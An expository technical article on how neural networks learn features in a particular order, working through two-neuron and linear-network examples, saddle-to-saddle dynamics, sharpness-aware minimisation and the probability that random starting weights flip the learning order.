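# The order in which neural networks learn features, and when the random starting weights change it

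## Features, seeds and what it means to learn one thing before another

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Networks usually learn some regularities in those examples well before others. A network that learns to recognise cars may respond to wheels early in training and to headlights much later, or never. In some settings the examples alone determine this order, but in others it also depends on the random starting weights. Two runs on the same pictures can then learn wheels and headlights in opposite orders, or one run can learn only wheels and the other only headlights. This affects how well anyone can predict what a training run will produce.

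### The network and its training

The simplest network that shows all of this has two layers. The first contains m hidden neurons. Neuron j holds a list of weights w_j, takes the inner product of w_j with the input x (multiply entry by entry, then add), and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function σ, the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The second layer multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight a_j and adds everything up:

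f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x)

A loss function measures how wrong a network's outputs are. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared loss, the average of ½(y − f(x))² over the data, where y is the right answer and f(x) is the network's output. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for sorting inputs into classes. The network produces one score per class, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class. Under either loss, an example that the network already gets right (by a wide margin, in the cross-entropy case) has almost no further effect on the weights.

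Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one small step, w ← w − η∇L(w), where ∇L points in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest and η, the learning rate, scales the step. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w). *A New Complexity Result for Strongly Convex Optimization* (2025) describes gradient descent as Euler's method for solving this equation approximately. Theorists like gradient flow because they can sometimes solve it by hand.

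The starting weights are usually independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. They have to differ from neuron to neuron, since neurons with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. Kunin and colleagues multiply the size of the weights by an adjustable factor α. When α is far below 1, the network's first outputs are close to zero, which is called *small initialisation*, and when α is very large, the network hardly learns new features.

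### What a seed fixes

A seed is the starting number that determines the whole sequence a computer's random number generator produces. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) lists three things in a typical training run that depend on random numbers: the starting weights, the order of the examples, and data augmentation, which means random alterations of the examples such as flips and crops. The paper also tests the effect of varying each one alone. After four passes through the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation across runs of 0.45 percentage points when all three varied and 0.38 when only the starting weights did. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports similar measurements for a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting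 weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did.

Each source of variation alone produces most of the spread, so the combined spread is smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Training amplifies small differences wherever they come from. In the 2023 experiments, changing a single starting weight made two short runs disagree on about 7% of their predictions. A spread in final scores is therefore poor evidence about what the starting weights in particular do.

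Papers also differ in what their "seed" controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the starting weights, but the code that shuffled the data did not use it, so all three runs in each comparison used the same batches in the same order. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) deliberately uses separate seeds for the model and the data. *The FID Lottery* (2026), on image generators, also considers the random noise that enters the loss at every step. No seed controls the variation that arises when parallel hardware adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds differently. Researchers can only switch that variation off, which reduces speed by roughly 15% in one common software library, according to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021). Theoretical work mostly isolates the effect of the starting weights, and *seed*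 here refers to those weights unless data order is mentioned explicitly.

### Features, and when a network has learned one

A feature is a direction or pattern in the input that helps to predict the label. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, most photographs of a car show both its wheels and its headlights, and either is enough to recognise it. Some photographs show only one, since a car that faces the camera may hide its wheels. To see whether real networks differ in which features they rely on, Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, from different seeds and mapped which parts of a car picture each copy used. The maps differed from copy to copy.

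Mathematically, each feature is a vector v of length 1, and different features are at right angles. The *initial overlap* of a neuron with a feature is the inner product w_j·v before training. With Gaussian starting weights, it is a random number centred on zero, so among many neurons a few point somewhat towards wheels and a few others towards headlights. *Signal strength* is how strongly the data drive the network to learn a feature, and it grows with the feature's size, its frequency and its correlation with the label. Allen-Zhu and Li define it exactly for their network. They raise the size z of the feature in each part of a picture to a power q set by the activation, add the results over the parts, and average over the data, counting only pictures of the right class.

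The *learning time* of a feature is the training step at which the network's alignment with it rises from near zero to a chosen level. The level is a convention, and the choice hardly matters when the rise is abrupt. Kunin and colleagues use a similar quantity, the *jump time*, which is when a neuron's weights first reach length 1 after starting far below it. The *learning order* is the ranking of features in one run by learning time. An *order flip* happens when changing only the seed makes two features swap places in that ranking.

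### What can differ between two seeds

A jump time belongs to a neuron and a learning time to a feature. The distinction matters because the least interesting effect of a seed is to change which neuron learns which feature. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer leaves the network's function unchanged, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990). *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues other changes that preserve the function, such as doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its output weight. Finding the wheel detector at neuron 7 in one network and neuron 212 in another therefore does not by itself show any difference in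 what the networks learned, or when.

A seed can also change which feature the network learns first. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) gives a small example, using a network where each input coordinate has its own weights and the coordinates' strengths range from 1 to 6. The network was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant of gradient descent that computes each gradient at a slightly shifted point. From one random start, the coordinates grew in turn from the third to the sixth. From another, they still grew one after the other, but the details of the order differed.

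Finally, a seed can change which features the network ever learns. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU neurons on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Random starts led to six distinct solutions in two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions, so relabelling can't turn one into the other.

### Two neurons and two features, worked by hand

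An example small enough to solve shows how these effects can be separated. Each picture is divided into patches, and the network applies both its neurons to every patch and adds up the results. A patch with wheels is the vector v₁, a patch with headlights is v₂, and all other patches are blank. The output weights stay at 1. The activation is σ(z) = z³/3 for positive z, where its slope is z², and zero otherwise. The correct output is 1 for a car and 0 for a blank picture. The network gets blank pictures right from the start, so only the car pictures affect training.

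Suppose that half the car pictures show only wheels and the other half only headlights. Under the squared loss, gradient flow gives for each overlap u between a neuron and a feature

du/dt = ½(1 − f)u²

where f is the output on a picture with that feature. As long as f is small, 1 − f is about 1 and the solution is 1/u(t) = 1/u(0) − t/2. Call a feature learned when some neuron's overlap with it reaches ½ (f is then still only about 0.04, so the approximation holds). That happens at t = 2(1/u(0) − 2), with u(0) the largest initial overlap. Three starts give the following.

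| Starting weights | Neuron 1: wheels, headlights | Neuron 2: wheels, headlights | One feature per picture | Both features in every picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels ahead | 0.10, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.05 | wheels at 16, headlights at 36 | wheels at about 8, headlights never |
| Wheels ahead, neurons swapped | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.02 | wheels at 16, headlights at 36 | wheels at about 8, headlights never |
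| Headlights ahead | 0.02, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.03 | headlights at 16, wheels at 36 | headlights at about 8, wheels never |

Swapping the neurons only changes their names, so at every moment of training the network computes the same function as it would have without the swap. If headlights start ahead instead, the network learns them first. When each picture has only one feature, this difference is temporary. The overlaps with each feature keep growing until the output on that feature's pictures is 1, so every run ends with both features learned.

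The last column comes from different data. If every car picture shows both wheels and headlights, the two features share a single error, and all four overlaps follow du/dt = (1 − f)u² with the same f. Hence 1/u falls by the same amount for all four. When wheels are ahead, the leading wheel overlap grows until it brings f to 1 almost by itself, at u ≈ 1.44. No error remains, so training stops. For that overlap, 1/u has fallen by 9.31, from 10 to about 0.69. For the largest headlight overlap, 1/u has therefore fallen from 20 to about 10.69, giving u ≈ 0.094. The network is right on every training picture, but for a car with only its headlights visible, it would output about 0.0003 instead of 1.

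### Why convex training escapes the problem

Much of classical machine learning avoids this problem because its loss functions are convex, meaning that the straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that a convex function can have many minimisers, but a strongly convex function, one that curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola, has exactly one. Linear models on a fixed list of features have convex losses, and an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights, makes them strongly convex. Gradient flow then converges to the same minimiser from every seed. *A New Complexity Result for Strongly Convex Optimization* proves that the distance to the minimiser at time t is at most e^(−μt) times the initial distance, where μ measures the curvature.

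In linear regression with uncorrelated features, some weights still settle faster than others, but their starting values have little influence on the order. A weight approaching 1 obeys du/dt = s(1 − u), where s is set by the data. Starting at 0.05 instead of 0.10 makes it take about 9% longer to reach ½. In the two-neuron network, the same difference more than doubled the learning time, from 16 to 36, because an overlap u there grows in proportion to u², so a larger starting value also makes it grow faster.

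Neural networks can come close to the convex case. If the weights W barely move from their starting values W₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ⟨W − W₀, ∇f(W₀, x)⟩

In the neural tangent kernel regime, the gradient ∇f(W₀, x) acts as a long list of features fixed at initialization, and training changes only how much weight each gets. Kunin and colleagues' networks end up in this regime when α is very large. Infinitely wide networks reach it too, and *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes that the spectrum of the initial kernel then determines which functions the network is biased towards. At finite width, the seed still matters in one respect, because it determines which features are on the list.

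Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether different sets of fixed features, which distinguish kernel models from one another, could also account for differences between ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best of ten kernel models reached 64.4% accuracy. Averaging the outputs of all ten gave 67.4%, and training a single model on all their features together gave 69.4%. Averaging helped because it pooled more features, and joint training pooled them better. Joint training did not help ten ResNet-34 networks, which reached 93.7% individually, 95.0% when their outputs were averaged, and 93.1% when trained together as one large network. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, averaging raised accuracy from 71.7% to 76.9%, although the individual networks' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Networks with nearly the same score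 had apparently learned different things, and a larger pool of fixed features does not explain the gain from averaging them.

### The two open questions

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers who average results across seeds are treating seed-specific details as noise, often without having decided to. Treating these details as noise is clearly right for the numbering of neurons, but whether it is right for the order in which features are learned and the final set of features depends on two things.

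In the two-neuron example with one feature per picture, the data and the starting weights both affect the order. The time to learn a feature is (1/s)(1/u(0) − 2), where s is the share of car pictures that show the feature and u(0) depends on the starting weights. If wheels appear in four fifths of the pictures and headlights in one fifth, the start that favoured headlights no longer flips the order, and the network learns wheels at time 22.5 and headlights at 40. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that in their setting the starting weights can still flip the order when one feature has a consistent advantage, but the relative influence of the data and the starting weights differs in other networks and with other data.

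The other question is whether a flip has a lasting effect. In the worked example, that depended only on whether the two features appeared in the same pictures. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines a broader version of this question in image classifiers and finds that how much of the initialization survives in the finished network depends on the rest of the training procedure.

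## When the data alone decide the order

In the two-neuron example, an overlap grew in proportion to its own square, so a small head start turned into a large one and either feature could be learned first, depending on the seed. In a linear network, every overlap instead grows at a percentage rate that depends only on the data. If the starting weights are small enough and the features differ clearly in strength, the network learns them in the same order for nearly every seed.

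### Growth in a linear network

A linear network is the earlier two-layer network without the activation. It can have several outputs, so a_j is now a list of weights, one for each output:

f(x) = a₁(w₁·x) + … + a_m(w_m·x) = Mx

The matrix M combines both layers. A single layer could compute the same function, but training two layers differs because the loss is no longer convex in the weights.

Take as the loss half the squared error, summed over the training examples. Let C be the sum of yxᵀ over the examples, which records how strongly each input goes with each output, and let Σ be the sum of xxᵀ, which records how the inputs go with one another. Gradient flow is then

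da_j/dt = (C − MΣ)w_j  and  dw_j/dt = (C − MΣ)ᵀa_j

If the weights start at a size of about ε, the entries of M start at about ε², since M is a product of two layers. Early in training MΣ is therefore negligible and only C matters. The singular value decomposition splits C into separate parts:

C = s₁q₁r₁ᵀ + s₂q₂r₂ᵀ + …

The features here are the input directions r_k. Each is paired with an output direction q_k, and the singular value s_k, which measures the strength of the link between them, is the feature's signal strength. If g is the overlap w_j·r_k and p is a_j·q_k, the equations reduce to dg/dt = s_k p and dp/dt = s_k g, so the sum g + p grows as exp(s_k t) while the difference g − p shrinks as exp(−s_k t). Every neuron has the same growth rate along a given direction, whatever its starting weights.

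Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, followed this growth to its end. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal size and special starting weights that keep the directions from interfering with one another. The strength u of one direction in M then obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u), with the solution

u(t) = s·exp(2st) / (exp(2st) − 1 + s/u(0))

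This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at t = ln(s/u(0) − 1)/(2s). The data mostly determine this time because the strength s divides the whole expression, while the starting size u(0) appears only inside a logarithm.

A later paper by the same three researchers, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), modeled how people acquire concepts by training networks of this kind on items and their properties. A small example in that style uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. With one input per item and one output per property, C has four directions. The times below are for u(0) = 0.0001.

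| Direction | Strength | Time to half its final height |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.92 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.82 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.61 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.61 |

The network first predicts the same average list of properties for every item. It then separates animals from plants, and only later a canary from a salmon. At time 1.92, the animal-plant direction has reached about 4% of its final strength and the last two directions about 0.5%. The animal-plant direction would overtake the first direction only if the first started more than 100 times smaller. If the common starting value were 0.00000001, the first would have to start more than 10,000 times smaller.

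Saxe and colleagues checked their formula against simulations on a larger data set of the same type, with 32 items and 1,000 properties that they generated from a five-level family tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights stayed close to the formula, even though their directions interfered with one another. A network with a tanh activation (an S-shaped function that is nearly linear around zero) also stayed close to it, but the researchers caution that this agreement probably depends on the task.

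The data can also decide which features the finished network contains. Saxe and colleagues show that when the hidden layer has fewer neurons than C has directions, training can settle only on the strongest directions that fit, because every other selection is an unstable resting point.

### How often a seed can still flip the order

This argument had a gap because it relied on special starting weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) replaced them with independent Gaussian weights of standard deviation ε. Its Theorem 4 covers the early phase, where only C matters. If s₁ is strictly larger than s₂, then when a neuron's weights along the top direction reach a size of order 1, its weights along all other directions together are of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

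The top direction grows from about ε to 1 in time T = (1/s₁)ln(1/ε). In that time the second direction, which also starts at about ε, grows by a factor of exp(s₂T) = ε^(−s₂/s₁), so it reaches about ε^(1−s₂/s₁). With s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, that is about 0.1 for ε = 0.01 and about 0.01 for ε = 0.0001. When one component is fully grown while the others are still negligible, this is called timescale separation. It depends heavily on the gap between the strengths s₁ and s₂. If s₂ is 90% of s₁, the second direction reaches 0.63 and 0.40 for the same two values of ε, so there is little separation.

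The theorem describes the limit of small ε and leaves out constant factors, and the seed enters through those factors. A simplified model shows how much they matter. Give each of two directions a single weight that obeys dw/dt = s·w and starts at ε|z|, where z is a standard Gaussian number, and count the direction as learned when w reaches 1. The learning time is then (1/s)ln(1/(ε|z|)). With strengths 2 and 1, the weaker direction comes first if

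ln(1/(ε|z₂|)) < ½ ln(1/(ε|z₁|)),  which simplifies to  |z₁| < ε·z₂²

A standard Gaussian number lies within a small distance d of zero with probability about 0.8d, and z₂² averages 1, so the chance of an order flip is about 0.8ε. For a general strength ratio R, the condition becomes |z₁| < ε^(R − 1)·|z₂|^R, which gives the following chances.

| Ratio of strengths | Chance of a flip, ε = 0.01 | Chance of a flip, ε = 0.0001 |
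|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 1.1 | 36% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

For any ratio above 1, the chance goes to zero as ε shrinks, but very slowly when the features are nearly equal in strength.

Flips are even rarer in wider networks. In a linear network with 100 hidden neurons, the strength of a direction in M is the sum of contributions from all of them, so the part of the starting value that grows varies by only about 14% from seed to seed. At ε = 0.01 and a ratio of 2, a flip would require the stronger direction's growing part to be about 200 times smaller than usual, which practically never happens. Even at a ratio of 1.1, the added width lowers the chance of a flip from 36% to below 1%.

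### Plateaus and drops

The same equations explain why the loss of such a network falls in steps. When all weights are zero, the gradient is also zero, because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor. The loss can still decrease from there, so this point is a saddle, not a minimum. Training that starts nearby spends a long time on a plateau, where the loss barely changes, until the strongest direction is large enough to affect the loss, which then drops sharply. M now captures that direction and almost nothing else. The weights are close to another saddle, and the strongest remaining direction begins to grow exponentially. This pattern is usually called *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*.

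Zhang and colleagues cover many kinds of network by treating a layer as a sum of units. A unit may be a hidden neuron, a convolution kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head (the component of a transformer that selects which parts of the input to combine). They prove that any resting point of a narrow network reappears in every wider one, for example with the extra units set to zero. They also prove that a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one during training. Identical units stay identical in any layer, two units with proportional weights stay proportional in ReLU layers, and any linear dependence between units persists in linear layers.

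In this picture, each plateau corresponds to a function that a few units could compute, and each drop brings one or a few more units into use. Linear networks gain rank (more directions in M), ReLU networks gain kinks, and attention models gain active heads. Training follows this route only if some parts of the model develop much faster than others. In linear networks, the data cause some directions to be learned faster than others. When a unit's output is quadratic in its weights, the starting weights cause some units to grow faster than others.

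Zhang and colleagues tested the linear theory on real images. They trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell apart two handwritten digits from MNIST, using starting weights of about one millionth. The loss had two plateaus, each corresponding to a singular value in the theory. For the digits 0 and 1, these values are 4.20 and 3.90, so the theory predicts a short second plateau. For 3 and 5, they are 4.62 and 1.38, so it predicts a long one. The plateau lengths roughly matched these predictions, and the second plateau was longer for pairs that are harder to tell apart.

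If the singular values s₁ to s_r are all equal, the network learns all r directions in one drop in the loss instead of in stages. In simulations with three directions, Zhang and colleagues found that making the singular values more similar shortened the plateaus of a linear network, and making them equal left only the first plateau. One direction still crosses the threshold before another, and which one does so depends on the random starting weights. In the single-weight model, the typical gap between two equally strong directions is about 0.9/s. Both take about 4.6/s to arrive for ε = 0.01 and 9.2/s for ε = 0.0001, so the gap becomes a negligible part of training as ε shrinks. The canary-salmon and oak-rose directions are equally strong, and any rotation of the pair describes C equally well, so the data do not single out those two directions.

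Larger starting weights also weaken the pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that the plateaus shortened as they raised the starting scale, but networks at intermediate scales still learned roughly from simple to complex.

### How much of this has a proof

Theorem 4 covers the departure from the first saddle. For later saddles, Zhang and colleagues give a heuristic argument, and they call predicting the next saddle in a general linear network an open problem. A complete proof exists for a simpler model, the diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input coordinate i by the product of its own two weights, u_i and v_i. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) derived an algorithm that computes every saddle and jump time from the data, in the limit where the starting scale α goes to zero. Every coordinate starts with the same weights, so the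 model has no random seed. Jump times grow in proportion to ln(1/α), and multiplying the starting weights by a random factor would only add a constant to that logarithm.

Correlated inputs can make the order more complicated than strongest to weakest. In one of Pesme and Flammarion's examples, the correct coefficients are −0.2 and 2. The network's coefficients start at (0, 0), jump to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and finally to (−0.2, 2). The first coefficient initially has the wrong sign because its input correlates with the second input and at first substitutes for it. The coefficient then returns to zero before taking the right sign. The data determine this whole sequence, but ranking the features by strength would not predict it.

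With a single output, C has only one row and therefore only one direction, so a linear network learns in a single stage. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) prove a similar result for deep networks with smooth activations. Even when the target contains several non-linear features, the network leaves the first saddle along one direction, the average of yx, and its overlaps with the features grow together in proportions that the target and the input correlations fix in advance.

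Rawal and DeWeese also calculate how long the first plateau lasts. If r layers start at scale ε and the others at ordinary size, the time grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2 and as ε^(−(r−2)) for r ≥ 3. For ε = 0.01, this gives about 4.6, 100 and 10,000 for two, three and four small layers, ignoring constants. The two-layer order is so insensitive to the starting weights because of the logarithm, which is absent when more layers start small.

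### Other orders that come from the data

Some networks learn in a fixed order without any plateaus. In the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights barely move, the error splits into components that shrink independently, each as exp(−λt) with its own rate λ. A component halves in time 0.69/λ whatever its initial size, so the network's starting output doesn't affect which components halve first. Slowly varying components tend to have the largest λ, so networks fit the low frequencies of a target function before the high ones, which is called *spectral bias*. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) cites evidence for this bias from several groups since 2018. Zhang and colleagues point out that, unlike in saddle-to-saddle learning, the loss in this regime falls throughout training, quickly at first and then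 more slowly.

Refinetti and colleagues studied a different order, that of the statistics of the inputs. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-34, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and on three artificial copies of them, always from the same starting weights, and tested every network on the real photographs. The crudest copy kept only the mean and covariance of the pixels in each class, so its images look like coloured noise. For about the first 50 steps, a network trained on this copy had the same test accuracy as one trained on the real photographs. A better copy, produced by image generators, matched for about 1,000 steps, and the most realistic one for about 2,000. The network's accuracy therefore depends only on simple statistics of the images early in training, and on finer structure later. The paper calls this the *distributional simplicity bias*.

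A network can learn simple statistics before complex ones without learning simple functions first. Refinetti and colleagues trained a single neuron to separate two rectangular clouds of points. Its decision boundary in this task is always a straight line, so the function it computes never becomes more complex. The neuron first set the line using the difference between the two class means, then turned it to account for the covariances. After that, higher-order statistics moved the line towards the best possible boundary.

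Belrose and colleagues tested the same idea in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* by editing images of one class so that their low-order statistics matched those of another. Early in training, networks assigned the edited images to the second class. The paper also reports evidence for the bias in language models, where the frequencies of short word sequences take the place of means and covariances.

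These findings are of little help in predicting which of two features of the same kind a network learns first. Wheels and headlights, for example, could easily involve statistics of the same order and similar spatial frequencies, and then neither bias would predict their order. Matching accuracies are also weaker evidence than matching predictions, since two networks can have the same accuracy but classify different pictures correctly.

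Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, separate early from late features more sharply. They study outputs that depend on the input only through a few hidden directions, some easy to learn and some hard. For example, if the output depends on two coordinates z₁ and z₂ and stays the same when they swap, the direction z₁ + z₂ is easy and z₁ − z₂ is hard. Swapping the coordinates reverses the sign of z₁ − z₂ without changing the output, so this direction cancels out of averages over the data. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent learns easy directions in a number of steps that does not grow with the input dimension. Montanari and Wang prove that after any such fixed number of steps, the weights are still almost perpendicular to the hard directions. The random starting weights do not affect which directions are hard.

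Whether the network later finds the hard directions depends on the amount of data. When the output is the square of one hidden coordinate, Montanari and Wang predict that a single neuron needs about six training examples per input dimension, and their simulations match this prediction. The link between their proof and this later stage of training is a hypothesis, supported by a heuristic argument and simulations.

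### An optimiser that brings weak features forward

All these results assume ordinary gradient descent or something close to it. With sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a slightly shifted point, the same data can produce the opposite order. *Minor First, Major Last* analyses this in a diagonal linear network with a single training example, whose coordinates have strengths μ₁ < μ₂ < … < μ_d. After a convenient rescaling of time, gradient descent makes coordinate j grow at the rate 2μ_j, so the strongest always leads. Under the standard form of sharpness-aware minimisation the rate is

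2μ_j(1 − ρμ_j/n)

where ρ is the size of the shift and n is a measure of the current weights that increases as they grow. The shift moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, and most of this movement falls on the strong coordinates. While the weights are small, it can cancel their growth or even reverse it.

One of the paper's examples has strengths 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, with ρ = 1 and every weight starting at 0.4. The value of n then starts at about 7.8, and the five growth rates are 3.9, 3.6, 2.8, 1.4 and −0.4, so at first the weakest coordinate grows fastest and the strongest shrinks. As n increases, the highest rate shifts to stronger coordinates, and once n passes 15 the strongest coordinate has it. In the simulation, each coordinate in turn became the largest, from weakest to strongest.

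The starting scale matters much more here than under gradient descent. For these strengths, all coordinates shrink to zero if the weights start below about 0.2, and the strongest coordinate leads from the beginning if they start above about 0.77. Small convolutional networks trained on MNIST behaved similarly. Heat maps showed that networks trained with gradient descent relied mainly on the bright strokes of the digits, while those trained with sharpness-aware minimisation relied more on the dark background.

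The theory gives every weight the same starting value, so the order it predicts depends on the data, the shift size and the starting scale, but not on the seed. The two runs mentioned earlier, in which the detailed order changed with the seed, come from an appendix that uses random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.65 and ρ = 0.1. One run began at the third coordinate, and the other began at the second and skipped the fourth. Two runs are too few to show how common such changes are, but the changes are not surprising, because starting weights at that scale are far from small and neighbouring strengths such as 5 and 6 are close together. Flips are common under those conditions in the single-weight model too.

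The outcome depends even more on the starting weights in a variant of the method that shifts every weight by the same amount ρ. With this variant, a coordinate in a two-layer diagonal network grows only if its weights start above ρ. Coordinates that start below ρ shrink to zero, however strong they are in the data. On the same example, gradient descent eventually aligns with the strongest coordinate from any positive starting weights.

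## When the starting weights help decide the order

In the two-neuron example, unlike in a linear network, larger overlaps grew at a higher percentage rate, so making all the starting weights smaller would not have changed which feature the network learned first.

### Faster than exponential growth

Suppose a neuron's overlap w with a feature of signal strength s obeys

dw/dt = s·w^(p−1)

With p = 2 this is the exponential growth of a linear network. For p ≥ 3, dividing by w^(p−1) and integrating gives

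1/w(t)^(p−2) = 1/w₀^(p−2) − (p − 2)·s·t

where w₀ is the starting overlap. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero, which makes w infinite, at the take-off time

t = 1/((p − 2)·s·w₀^(p−2))

For the wheels in the two-neuron example, p = 3, s = ½ and w₀ = 0.10, so take-off comes at time 20. The learning time was 16 because the overlap passed ½ shortly before take-off.

In this formula the starting overlap matters as much as the strength, or more. Doubling s halves the take-off time. Doubling w₀ also halves it for p = 3, and quarters it for p = 4. If feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, the weaker one takes off first when

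w₂/w₁ > (s₁/s₂)^(1/(p−2))

where w₁ and w₂ are the sizes of the two starting overlaps. The scale of the starting weights has dropped out. Take p = 3, strengths 2 and 1, and starting overlaps of 0.01 with the strong feature and 0.03 with the weak one. The weak feature takes off at time 33 and the strong one at 50. With starting overlaps a hundred times smaller, the times become 3,333 and 5,000, and the weak feature still wins. When it takes off, the strong feature's overlap has only tripled.

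The rule also explains the earlier case in which wheels appeared in four fifths of the pictures and headlights in one fifth. Headlights started ahead by a factor of 2 but needed a factor of 4 to come first, so the network still learned wheels first.

The power p depends on how many small quantities are multiplied together in a neuron's output. If the output weights are fixed, a cubic activation gives p = 3, as in the two-neuron example. If the output weights also start small and grow with the input weights, p rises by one, so a squared activation gives p = 3. Kunin and colleagues define p more generally for two-layer networks, using a neuron's *utility*, which is the average product of its output and the network's current error. The lowest power in the expansion of the utility around zero weights is p. A neuron takes off once its utility, added up over time, reaches a threshold that depends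 only on its starting size. Raising the starting size from 0.01 to 0.03 lowers that threshold by 24% for p = 2, by 67% for p = 3 and by 89% for p = 4.

### How often one neuron picks the weaker feature

With Gaussian starting weights, a neuron's overlaps with two perpendicular features are independent Gaussian numbers of the same spread. The ratio of their sizes exceeds r with probability 1 − (2/π)·arctan(r), so the chance of an order flip, meaning that the weaker feature comes first, is

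1 − (2/π)·arctan((s₁/s₂)^(1/(p−2)))

| Ratio of strengths | Chance of a flip, p = 3 | Chance of a flip, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 47% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 44% |
| 2 | 30% | 39% |
| 4 | 16% | 30% |
| 10 | 6% | 19% |

At a ratio of 2, the corresponding chance for a single weight that grows exponentially was 0.8% for ε = 0.01, and it approached zero as ε shrank. Here it stays at 30% or 39% however small the starting weights are. For p = 3, two independent seeds would disagree about the order 42% of the time.

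When two features are equally strong and p = 3, the slower one typically takes about 2.4 times as long to learn as the faster one, at any starting scale. Under exponential growth, the gap between equally strong features instead becomes a negligible part of training as the starting weights shrink.

This simplified model leaves out saturation, so its overlaps grow to infinity instead of stopping when the error is gone. It also leaves out interaction between features, so learning one doesn't reduce the error that drives the other. Finally, it treats negative overlaps like positive ones, which is right for p = 4 but not for the one-sided activation of the two-neuron example, where a neuron with a negative overlap never responds to the feature. A single neuron with that activation would learn the weaker feature first in 43% of the runs in which it learned anything, because often only one of the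 two features has a positive overlap.

### What width changes

Each of a network's m neurons starts with its own random overlap with each feature, and the neuron with the largest overlap is the first to learn that feature. The starting weights therefore affect the order of two features through the largest overlap with each. The largest of m Gaussian numbers is close to √(2 ln m) standard deviations, and as m grows, it varies less from seed to seed relative to its size.

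A rough calculation shows how quickly flips disappear. The chance that a Gaussian number exceeds x standard deviations is about e^(−x²/2), ignoring factors that change slowly. The stronger feature's best overlap therefore lies near the x at which m·e^(−x²/2) is 1. The weaker feature needs an overlap above rx, with r = (s₁/s₂)^(1/(p−2)), and the expected number of neurons that have one is

m·e^(−r²x²/2) = m·m^(−r²) = m^(−(r² − 1))

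At a strength ratio of 2, the chance of a flip falls roughly as 1/m³ for p = 3 and as 1/m for p = 4. At a ratio of 1.1, it falls only as 1/m^0.21 for p = 3 and as 1/m^0.1 for p = 4. These rates leave out factors that are large enough to matter at realistic widths, so the table gives values from numerical integration over the two maxima.

| Strengths and power | 1 neuron | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 1,000 neurons |
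|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 2, p = 3 | 30% | 4% | 0.03% | about one in a million |
| Ratio 2, p = 4 | 39% | 19% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Ratio 1.1, p = 3 | 47% | 40% | 32% | 23% |
| Ratio 1.1, p = 4 | 48% | 45% | 41% | 36% |

In a wide network, the starting weights rarely flip the order of clearly unequal features, especially for p = 3. When two features are nearly equal, which one is learned first remains close to a coin toss. Features count as nearly equal up to a ratio of about 1 + (p − 2)/(2 ln m). For p = 3, this limit is about 1.11 with 100 neurons and 1.07 with 1,000, so making a network ten times wider narrows the range only slightly.

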